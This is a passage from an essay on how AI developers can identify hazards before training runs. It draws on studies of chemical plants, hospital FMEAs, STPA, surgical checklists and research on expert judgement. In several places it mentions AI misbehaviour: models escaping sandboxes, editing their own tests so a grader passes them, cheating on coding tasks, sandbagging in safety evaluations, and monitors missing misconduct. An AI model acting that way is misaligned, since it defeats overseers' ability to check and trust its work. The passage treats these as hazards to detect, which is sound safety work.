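The teams agreed more closely on how events ranked than on how frequent they were. All six teams that estimated frequencies ranked a truck's tank bursting among the least likely events. The seventh team instead counted how many independent faults would have to coincide, and ranked the same event among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the seventh team's ranking to the counting method, which gives strong and weak barriers equal weight.

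The teams also interpreted terms differently. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the whole tank vanished and released everything at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one considered only a partial rupture of the roof. Partly for this reason, estimates of how far a dangerous concentration of gas would spread ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

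An AI developer has even less failure data than a chemical plant, so it should expect numerical estimates to vary at least as much. Before two teams rate the chance that a model "escapes its sandbox", the developer should remove avoidable differences by writing down whether one unanswered request to an outside computer counts, how many attempts the run includes and which tools the model has. The teams should also distrust their own error margins. Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's stated range of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

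### Checking the lists against real hazards

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl and her colleagues then compared the two hospital FMEAs with incidents that staff had reported at the same hospitals over three years. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the 22 incidents that fell within the scope of the analyses, or 59%. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of.

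With so few incidents, a single report changes the result by almost five percentage points. Shebl and colleagues also cite a comparison in which reporting systems captured only about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. The 59% is therefore rough, but the analysis clearly should have included omitted doses. Checking the incident database before the first meeting would probably have revealed them, and the researchers recommend using such sources.

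They also asked 56 other health professionals to review the analyses. Only three replied, all consultants, and one pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. Even with so few replies, the review found basic omissions, which is a good argument for outside review.

Construction contractors write method statements, which set out how they will do a job safely. In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006), Carter and Smith compared statements from three British projects with the hazards that each should have identified according to current knowledge. They report that at most 6.7% of the statements identified every hazard. The highest level of hazard identification was 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on the third.

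The nuclear industry's stricter habits may explain its lead, though one project per industry is weak evidence. For AI, it matters more that these contractors missed hazards their industry already knew about. A checklist could have included many of these, but not hazards that nobody had yet recorded. A comparison with current knowledge leaves those out too, so in a young field a contractor could score 90% and still have found a much smaller share of the real hazards.

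### Estimating what two teams missed

When no reference list exists, two independent teams can provide a rough estimate of how many hazards remain. Suppose the first team finds 20 hazards, the second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. Between them they have found 25. The second team found ten of the first team's 20 hazards, which is half. If it was just as good at finding the hazards that the first team missed, then its 15 hazards are about half of all the hazards there are:

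estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

About five hazards are therefore still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

The calculation depends on the teams being independent, and they rarely are. Both will find the obvious hazards, and the estimate will be too low if both lack the knowledge to find others. Suppose 20 further hazards involve an attack technique that nobody on either team has heard of. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the real total is 50.

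Other errors push the estimate up. A security team and a biology team may look for different hazards, so their findings overlap less even if few hazards remain. The overlap also shrinks if two teams describe the same hazard in different words and nobody spots the match.

For the English hospitals, the formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failures. By that estimate, each team found about a third of the total, and together they found 56%. Just three more matches would lower the estimate to 125. It also can't account for failures like the omitted doses, which neither team listed.

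A developer could use the method on an important training run by having two small teams list hazards separately before discussing them. If someone matched the entries carefully and found little overlap, the developer would have a strong reason to keep looking. A large overlap would be less informative, especially if both teams had used the same checklist or learned the job from the same colleague.

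### STPA against older methods

Supporters of STPA claim that it finds hazards that older methods miss. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner tested this with 21 students in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015). The students applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. With STPA, they identified more kinds of software safety requirement, but beginners took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

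Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found a smaller difference when they applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system. Each method found hazards of nearly every type. FMEA found more component failures, while STPA found more software errors and slightly more problems in the interaction between components. One would expect these differences from how the methods work, and they favour using both if there is time. Neither comparison had a full list of real hazards to check against, so a method that found more hazards may still have missed more of the important ones.

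Thomas and Van Houdt came closer to such a check in their aviation evaluation. Specialists from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. They then compared both sets of findings with safety problems that had emerged in operation, which neither the STPA teams nor the original assessors had known about. Participants reported that STPA had found real flaws the original teams had missed. Most also believed it would have caught the automation problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

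Hiding the later problems from the analysts was a good precaution, because hindsight makes almost any flaw look obvious. But the findings rest on the views of participants who had just been trained in STPA, and the belief about the 737 MAX is an opinion about an accident whose causes are now well known. The evaluation supports adding STPA to existing methods more strongly than it supports any figure for completeness.

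### Written methods in everyday use

A thorough method doesn't help if staff have no time to use it. Westgard quotes Dean Franklin and colleagues' estimate that a hospital FMEA takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 staff hours. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics but completed only eight assessments. They dropped seven of the others for lack of time and three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary.

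Checklists avoid this problem, and the best-known evidence about them comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports results for a 19-item list used at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams used it to confirm, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the list was introduced to 0.8% among 3,955 patients afterward, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

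The Canadian province of Ontario adopted surgical checklists in almost all its hospitals. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital started using a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

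Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that staff there had probably not really used the lists. The hospitals' very high compliance was self-reported, and someone can tick a box without having the conversation it stands for. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and researchers helped train their staff.

The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so part of the drop could have come from other improvements made in the same months, or from the staff knowing that researchers were watching. The Ontario result does not rule out a benefit, since it is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a slight increase. Together, the studies suggest that the effect of a checklist depends heavily on how an organisation introduces it, and that an order to use one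 achieves little.

People use the surgical list, like the checklist for the coding-agent run, to confirm that known precautions have been taken, which is easier than discovering new hazards.

### When documents replace thought

The strongest criticism of written methods is that people can produce the documents without doing the thinking. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier, supervised by the Ministry of Defence and with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

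Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, including the one that probably destroyed one of the planes. For decades, fuel could have reached a very hot pipe. The people preparing the case treated it as paperwork because they assumed that a fleet that had flown for some 30 years was safe. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the project went ahead as though the analysis were finished.

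Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Her criticism should worry AI developers, whose researchers would often be writing a safety case for a training run they badly want to start.

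Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod had a bad one, and that a careful analysis would have found the danger. Haddon-Cave took this view. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, having people who know the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage complacency. His inquiry was also able to use the written record to establish who had left which hazards open.

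The reply is fair, but it gives the developer no way to tell a good case from a bad one before an accident. One practical safeguard combines both positions. The research team writes the argument for starting the run, and someone who gains nothing from starting it gets the time and authority to challenge that argument. Any unresolved hazard then blocks approval until a named person resolves it or accepts it in writing.

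### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models could make written methods much faster, since they can fill in hundreds of worksheet rows in minutes. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate scenarios for their coding agent, which showed that producing enough of them is no longer the difficulty. It is harder to know whether the rows are correct and what is missing from them.

In *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, researchers at Fraunhofer, a German applied-research organisation, compare two ways of using a model to identify hazards. They object to just asking for a list, because the results are inconsistently structured and hard for reviewers to trace. In their alternative, the model first expands a short account of the system into a fuller description and a set of requirements, which an engineer reviews. The model then proposes hazards, using passages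 the software has retrieved from a collection of safety knowledge, and the engineer reviews these proposals too.

The researchers tried this on a limited manufacturing case in which people and machines work together. The structured workflow produced a better and more clearly organised list of hazards than an off-the-shelf model, and took less of the experts' time than traditional workshops. But the list was less complete than the one experts produced by themselves. The researchers' summary gives no figures, so the size of the gap is unclear, and newer models may well have narrowed it. The benefit of breaking the task into reviewed steps is more likely to last, because these steps also help people find the model's mistakes.

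Two runs of the same model are a poor substitute for two independent teams. Both runs rely on the same training data and will probably miss many of the same hazards, so the two-team formula would give far too low an estimate of how many were missed. A model is more useful after people have made their own list of hazards. Its suggestions can then help them find what they missed without influencing their thinking from the start.

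No one appears to have published a test of how completely any of these methods, with or without a language model, finds the hazards of a frontier AI system. A developer could start by planting known faults, such as an unblocked network connection and a grader that accepts altered tests, in a copy of a training set-up and counting how many each team finds. This would not measure how well the teams find kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

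## How trained experts identify hazards

Experienced people often sense danger before they can explain it. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a commander who led his crew to what looked like the source of a house fire and sprayed it with water. The water did not work as he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source of the fire was in the basement.

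The commander credited a sixth sense. The researchers think he noticed that heat, noise and the effect of water didn't go together as they had in the fires he knew.

### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the commanders recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. They compared options at only 18 points and had to invent a response at the other 11.

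Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. As Tissington (2004) explains in *Command decisions*, commanders who recognise a situation know what to expect, which goals are plausible, which cues matter and what people typically do. They then imagine taking the typical action. They go ahead if it would work, adjust the plan if they see a flaw, and consider a different action only if they can't fix the flaw.

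An engineer could find a hazard in the coding-agent run the same way. She reads that the grader runs whatever test files it finds in the sandbox, remembers an earlier model that edited its tests, and imagines the new model doing the same. She can do this without a guide word, but only if she knows about the earlier model.

The study is better evidence of how experts decide than of how well they decide. The researchers relied on the commanders' memories, sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. At a chemical plant, one commander cooled the storage tanks with water before applying foam, a sequence that a novice might well have got wrong. This dealt with the danger at the tanks, but he missed the new fire hazard it created when the runoff seeped into the basement of a neighbouring building.

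Recognition was also less useful in an unfamiliar situation. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. They relied on recognition at only 10 of the 22 decision points and eventually brought in consultants. A new kind of training run is probably more like that fire than a house fire, because experts won't have seen one before.

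Experts also have fewer cues when they review a plan. The commander in the burning house could feel the heat, but someone reviewing a training run before it starts has only a plan and some diagrams. Klein's findings therefore apply more directly to the engineer who watches the run than to the reviewer who approves it.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying errors of judgement, spent several years working with Klein on when professional intuition is reliable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and that people must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, but long-term political forecasting does not, however experienced the forecaster is.

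A person's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions because a mistaken intuition feels much like a correct one. Skill in one task can also create false confidence in another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

They were not writing about AI, and AI development contains tasks that meet the conditions to very different degrees:

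| Judgement | Are there reliable cues? | How soon do people learn whether they were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sandbox can reach the internet | Yes, because networks follow known rules | Within seconds, if someone tries to connect |
| Whether a model will cheat on its coding tasks | Some, but they may change as training continues | Within days, if someone reads the transcripts |
| Whether a released model will help someone build a biological weapon | Few, because there are hardly any cases to learn from | Perhaps never |

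A security engineer can therefore become an expert on isolation in a few years. The same engineer's opinion about biological weapons may be no better than anyone else's, even if the engineer is just as confident in it. Expertise about models may also go out of date, because each new model may behave differently from the last. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play, and nobody has worked with coding agents for that long.

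Misleading feedback is worse than slow feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Feedback could mislead AI developers in a similar way. If a monitor misses most misconduct, a month without alerts will make its reviewers trust it more. OpenAI also recognises the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety evaluation than it would in real use. An expert who learned from such evaluations would become more confident without becoming more skilled.

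### Workshops, red teams and advisory groups

A workshop is the simplest way for a company to collect expert judgement about a planned training run. But people become reluctant to raise doubts once their organisation has committed to a project. Klein's remedy is the premortem, in which the team imagines that the plan has already ended in disaster. Everyone spends two minutes writing down why, and a facilitator then goes around the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader.

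Kahneman and Klein both like this method because it draws on people's experience and counters their overconfidence. For the coding-agent run, asking "It is December and our model has attacked another company; what happened?" would probably produce more answers than "Does anyone have concerns?" The method is also quick enough to use before every large run, but participants can still only list causes they can imagine.

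Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In the set-up Mylius analysed, a red team designs attacks on the safeguards and a blue team maintains them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes expert red teaming among its "deep dives", slower investigations that check the results of automated tests. To test a monitor, red-teamers can pretend to be a misbehaving agent or train a model to misbehave, then measure how much of the bad behaviour the monitor detects.

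Red teaming gives experts the quick feedback that workshops lack. Someone who thinks the internet barrier has a gap can try to get through it and find out the same day. A successful attack proves that a hazard exists, but a failed one shows only that these people didn't find a way in with the time and access they had. A report that red-teamers found no serious problems therefore means little unless it also gives their skills, hours and permissions. OpenAI's framework sensibly suggests measuring red-teamers' success against the resources they used.

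Advisory groups weigh evidence that other people have gathered. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results before a covered deployment. Deciding whether a model had crossed a capability threshold also involved "holistic judgment" of everything known, including how sound the tests were. The group could ask for a deep dive or the opinion of independent experts.

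OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members and chair. Members served one-year terms, which the leadership could renew. The chair made any final decision for the group, but the leadership could also decide without the group's participation. The framework said the group should provide a diversity of perspectives, but it set no qualifications for membership.

By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, such a group is poorly placed to develop intuition. It judges few models, and severe harm is rare enough that a bad recommendation will usually look fine afterwards. Short terms bring in fresh opinions but give each member less practice. The group's value therefore depends heavily on how good its evidence is and how willing its members are to ask for more.

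### The Delphi method

Structured judgement adds rules for collecting and combining opinions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as the core principles of the Delphi method. Each expert first answers alone. The organiser then shows everyone the range of answers, usually with the reasons but without names, and the experts may revise their own answers. After two or more rounds, the organiser combines the final answers.

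Delphi's anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a famous scientist, but people can still move towards the middle of the group because it feels safer there. Close agreement in the last round therefore does not prove accuracy. Delphi also has no built-in way to find out which experts deserve more weight.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed the Classical Model, a method for combining expert opinions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it scores experts on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, and then uses those scores to weight their opinions on the questions the organiser needs answered.

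Experts answer each question with three numbers. Suppose a developer asks how many times programs in the coding-agent run will try to reach the internet. An expert who answers 2, 20 and 200 thinks there is a 5% chance that the number will be below 2, a 50% chance that it will be below 20, and a 95% chance that it will be below 200.

Seed questions should have the same subject and format as the questions of interest. The best ones ask about results that will arrive shortly after the session, because nobody can look them up. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a session with up to 35 questions of interest. An AI developer could easily produce these by asking how many alerts next week's runs will trigger, or how many of 1,000 attempts in a run the experts haven't seen involved altered tests.

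**The calibration score** measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's percentages imply. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four intervals. Suppose one expert's results are 6, 4, 4 and 6. The analyst measures the gap with this formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

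statistic = 2 × the sum of [actual count × ln(actual count ÷ expected count)]

Each outer interval contributes 6 × ln(6 ÷ 1), or 10.75. Each inner interval contributes 4 × ln(4 ÷ 9), or −3.24. The four contributions add up to 15.01, and the statistic is twice that, about 30.

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the fourth count follows from the other three and the total. For a statistic of 30, the score is about 0.0000014. This expert's ranges were far too narrow, containing only eight of the 20 true answers when they should have contained 18.

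Small differences between scores mean much less. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical ranges on ten questions. One also gets four middle values exactly right, but this moves some answers into a different interval, so he scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83. The chi-square distribution is also a rough approximation with so few questions. Analysts should therefore use the score to identify badly calibrated experts, not to rank good ones. They should also adjust scores before comparing tests of different lengths, since the same pattern of errors scores lower on a longer test.

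**The information score** rewards precision. Without it, experts could do well by giving enormous ranges. The analyst compares each expert's answer with a distribution that spreads probability evenly over the whole plausible range:

information = the sum of [interval's probability × ln(interval's probability ÷ interval's share of the range)]

If the answer to a question is a percentage, the range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 divides that range into intervals covering 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of it, and scores 1.15. An expert who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04, because those answers barely narrow the range. The analyst averages the scores over all the questions. If the plausible answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane advise using a logarithmic scale.

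**The weight** is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The following example uses real calibration scores for the counts shown, and invented information scores:

| Expert | Counts in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.0000014 | 2.0 | 0.0000028 | 0% |
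| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 84% |
| C | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 16% |

Expert A gives the most precise answers but has no influence on the combined estimate, because A is too poorly calibrated for precision to compensate. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance of more than 100 attempts to reach the internet, and C thinks there is a 40% chance. B's weight is 84% and C's is 16%, so the combined estimate is 0.84 × 10% + 0.16 × 40%, or about 15%.

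The method rests on the assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. That is reasonable if the developer wants to know how many alerts to expect, but much less certain for a catastrophe, because no seed question can test experts on events that have never happened. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some specialists in expert judgement reject the method altogether.

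Weighting experts' judgements can also lead a developer to overlook a hazard, because an expert who is very poor at estimating frequencies may be the only person who knows about a flaw in the sandbox. The developer should therefore keep every hazard that any expert names and apply the weights only to the numerical estimates. Cooke's model can't identify hazards, since someone has to think of a hazard before anyone can estimate how likely it is.

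### Structured judgement of AI risk

SaferAI, a research organisation, has used a modified Delphi study to estimate how much AI helps cyberattackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack.

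For one of these models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the four factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure. Each expert first worked alone, answering a fixed sequence of questions designed to reduce overconfidence, and arrived at a best guess and a range. The experts gave two rounds of estimates and discussed their disagreements with a facilitator in between. The researchers then ran many simulations from each expert's estimates and pooled the results.

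The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while estimates of damage have no such limit. But disagreement also grew as the test tasks became harder, so the experts differed most about the most capable systems, which developers most need to understand. The experts also varied greatly in how confident they were in their ability to judge their own uncertainty.

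Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree. This is fair for a first attempt, and it matches what happened with the chemical-plant teams, whose estimates for some accidents came closer together once the organisers had found the differing assumptions. SaferAI's six-step method does not include scoring the experts on seed questions. Adding that step would show whether some of the nine deserved more weight.

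Using nine people for one model is a lot of work, so SaferAI also tried language models as simulated experts. Their probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities often implied much less help from AI and were less uncertain, especially for very capable systems. One human expert checked all the simulated experts' estimates for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* also studies panels of language models, focusing on how to evaluate them. Until such evaluations exist for the question at hand, a developer would be unwise to treat a low, confident estimate from simulated experts as reassurance.

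Much larger panels exist for broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts on which AI risks deserve priority. A study like this can help a government or a company decide which risks to work on, but a research team can't use it to decide whether to start its run on Monday, because that depends on details such as who is on duty and what the sandbox can reach.

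### Training and qualifying experts

Nursing offers a good model of how to train people to recognise hazards. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the cues they were using. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, the researchers turned them into a training programme for new nurses, and the programme has spread widely.

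An AI developer could interview engineers who are good at spotting trouble in training runs. The interviewer would take them through real incidents and ask what they noticed first, what they expected to see instead and what a newcomer would have missed. Some answers would become cases for training other engineers. Others would be clear enough to add to a checklist, so trained judgement would gradually improve the written standard.

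Trainees need practice with quick and accurate feedback. They could review the plans for past training runs before learning how the runs turned out, or search a copy of a training set-up for faults planted by an instructor. Because few people will ever see many severe incidents, such exercises may be the only way to get enough practice. Some set-ups should have no planted faults, or trainees will learn to expect a fault every time and stop searching once they find one.

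Experts who give probabilities need separate training. Hanea and Nane recommend practice questions, sometimes on an unrelated subject such as the weather, so that people can concentrate on expressing uncertainty. They also recommend trying out the whole session on one or two specialists, who can point out ambiguous questions. A developer could keep a record of each expert's results across sessions, which would be better evidence of the expert's ability than a job title.

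Because expertise is uneven, a qualification should specify the task it covers. One person might qualify to review network isolation and another to judge biological risks, but neither would necessarily be competent to lead a hazard analysis. Qualifications should also expire, perhaps whenever the developer introduces a new kind of model or training.

No widely recognised qualifying test appears to exist for people who review AI training runs. Companies may train their reviewers privately, but outsiders cannot check what the training covers or whether anyone has failed it. Setting a pass mark for such a test would require evidence of how accurate good experts can be.

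## How accurate expert judgement is

Researchers have compared experts with fixed formulas for almost a century, mostly on predictions about people. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a formula for predicting which prisoners in Illinois would succeed on parole. It used 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job before, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

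Prison psychiatrists had access to the same facts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

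The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of experts with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Aegisdottir (2006) reports that he found formulas did at least as well as experts in all but one. Grove and Meehl later decided that the exception should have counted as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with experts, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in eight. A clear lead meant, for example, 60% correct predictions against 50%. Experts did as well as the formula or better in 53% of the studies. In the full analysis, published in 2000, the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

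If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because they usually had more information than the formula. In an early study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading personality tests and an eight-page form and interviewing each student. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

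Experience and professional training made little or no difference to accuracy, so an AI company can't assume that its most senior reviewers make the best predictions. When experts and a formula are equally accurate, the formula is usually cheaper. Meehl calculated that a case conference in the US veterans' health system cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

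### Why formulas do well

Recht explains much of this with arithmetic. Suppose an AI developer has records of 100 training runs that look alike on paper, and 20 of them led to a security incident. The developer scores each prediction as follows, counting the outcome as 1 if there was an incident and 0 if there wasn't:

error = (predicted probability − outcome)²

Anyone who uses only the recorded facts can do no better than to predict the actual rate, 20%, for every run. Now suppose a reviewer has a bad feeling about 20 of the runs, and ten of those do have incidents. Her feeling is informative, since only ten of the other 80 runs have one. Whether it improves the predictions depends on how the developer uses it:

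| Method | Prediction for the 20 suspicious runs | Prediction for the other 80 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula ignores her feeling | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| She treats her feeling as certain | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| The formula includes her feeling as another fact | 50% | 12.5% | 0.14 |

The reviewer has information that the formula lacks, but she does worse than the formula because she is overconfident. Adding her opinion to the formula gives the best result, and Grove and Meehl explicitly allow this. A developer could ask reviewers to record, before each run, whether that run worries them more than usual. After enough runs, the developer would know how much weight to give their worry.

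None of this helps a developer that doesn't know which facts to record. Recht stresses that Meehl's comparison requires a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed set of data. A developer asking what could go wrong in a training run has neither. Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and he credited clinicians with a special ability for "noticing the unusual". An engineer who realises that a model can rewrite its own tests is using that ability. A formula can include this danger only after someone has thought of it. The 136 studies therefore provide strong evidence about how to combine known warning signs, but very little about how well experts notice new hazards.

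Approving a run still involves combining known signs. Altered tests and attempts to reach the internet may be common enough to count, so a developer could score its runs much as Burgess scored prisoners and send those with the worst scores for a fuller review. The developer would have to keep the score up to date, because each new model changes the population of training runs, and Recht warns that formulas quickly lose accuracy as the population they describe changes. The developer would also have no past rate of catastrophes to start from.

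### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and a researcher then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one means he won't go.

Grove and Meehl think experts see exceptions to the formula far too often. When an expert agrees with the formula, the two are equally accurate. If experts were usually right when they overrode it, they would therefore be more accurate overall. The studies show that they aren't, so most of their disagreements with the formula must be mistakes.

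This doesn't quite prove that deliberate overrides are bad. Experts also disagree with formulas because they weigh the same facts differently from case to case, and those errors could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Grove and Meehl acknowledge this, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated deliberate overrides from inconsistency. In the meantime, they would have experts override a formula only when the evidence is very clear.

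The hip cast is good evidence because anyone can check it and everyone knows what it implies. An open route from the sandbox to the internet is similar, so an engineer who finds one should be able to stop the run whatever its screening score. A feeling that the new model is trustworthy has neither advantage. The harm a mistake would do also matters, since an unnecessary day of checks does far less damage than an unnecessary gap in the isolation. A company could therefore reasonably let any reviewer add a safeguard on a hunch but require checkable evidence from anyone who wants to remove one.

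### Doctors and diagnostic rules

Formulas have done less well against doctors making a diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons across 13 conditions, including blood clots, appendicitis and broken ankles. The formula and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 comparisons. The formula missed more in eight and fewer in two, where it also raised more false alarms.

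One of the studies covered almost 8,000 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lungs. Of the patients doctors considered low-risk, 3.1% had a clot, compared with 3.2% of those the rule classed as low-risk. In another study of similar size, 1.3% of the patients cleared by a stricter rule had a clot, compared with 3.0% of those cleared by doctors. But the stricter rule cleared only 24% of patients, while doctors cleared 67%, so following it would have meant further tests for many more people.

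Sanders and colleagues conclude that doctors and rules probably differ mainly in their thresholds. People who review AI systems may differ in the same way. Two people can agree that a training run has a 5% chance of an incident and still disagree about whether to start it. More expertise won't resolve that disagreement, but a written limit on acceptable risk would.

In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had collected patient information in a structured way, which could include the facts that the rule used. This may be one reason they did so well. If so, a form that prompts experts to check the right facts could provide much of a formula's benefit while leaving the decision to them. But the review didn't test that explanation, and most of the studies had weaknesses that could have biased their results.

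### Finding hazards on building sites

Construction researchers have tested how well people find hazards for themselves, a skill closer to hazard identification. The Construction Industry Institute's *Strategies for improving hazard recognition* reports field tests in which American work crews identified fewer than half of the hazards around them before starting work. The researchers gave them one of three tools: a virtual building site for training, a safety-planning aid, or a board with visual cues. According to ENR's *CII research shows potential for safety productivity gains*, a trade-press report that quotes team member Matthew Hallowell, one group went from recognising 27% of hazards to 79%.

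Other crews started from a higher level. Six crews on two American projects recognised an average of 54% of hazards at first. With prompts based on sources of energy, such as gravity and electricity, they recognised 77% while planning the work and another 6% while doing it. They still missed about one hazard in six. *Topics in Construction Safety and Health*, a collection of research summaries, also reports that participants recognised 77% of hazards after playing a training game set on a simulated site.

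The field tests used a "multiple-baseline" design, in which crews start using a tool at different times. If each crew improves only after it gets the tool, better weather or a new safety campaign is unlikely to be the cause. The percentages still depend on the researchers' own list of hazards.

More of the usual safety training may not be enough. In *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary training and written job hazard analyses haven't solved the problem of missed hazards because their designers didn't understand why workers miss them. PlaceMakers' *Energy-based hazard recognition*, an article on a building-trade website, describes an American study based on 4,800 worker-hours of observation. The researchers attributed 35% of missed hazards to the limits of human perception and 20% to the unpredictability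 of the work. Prompts can help with perception, but someone has to check again during the job for hazards that nobody could have predicted.

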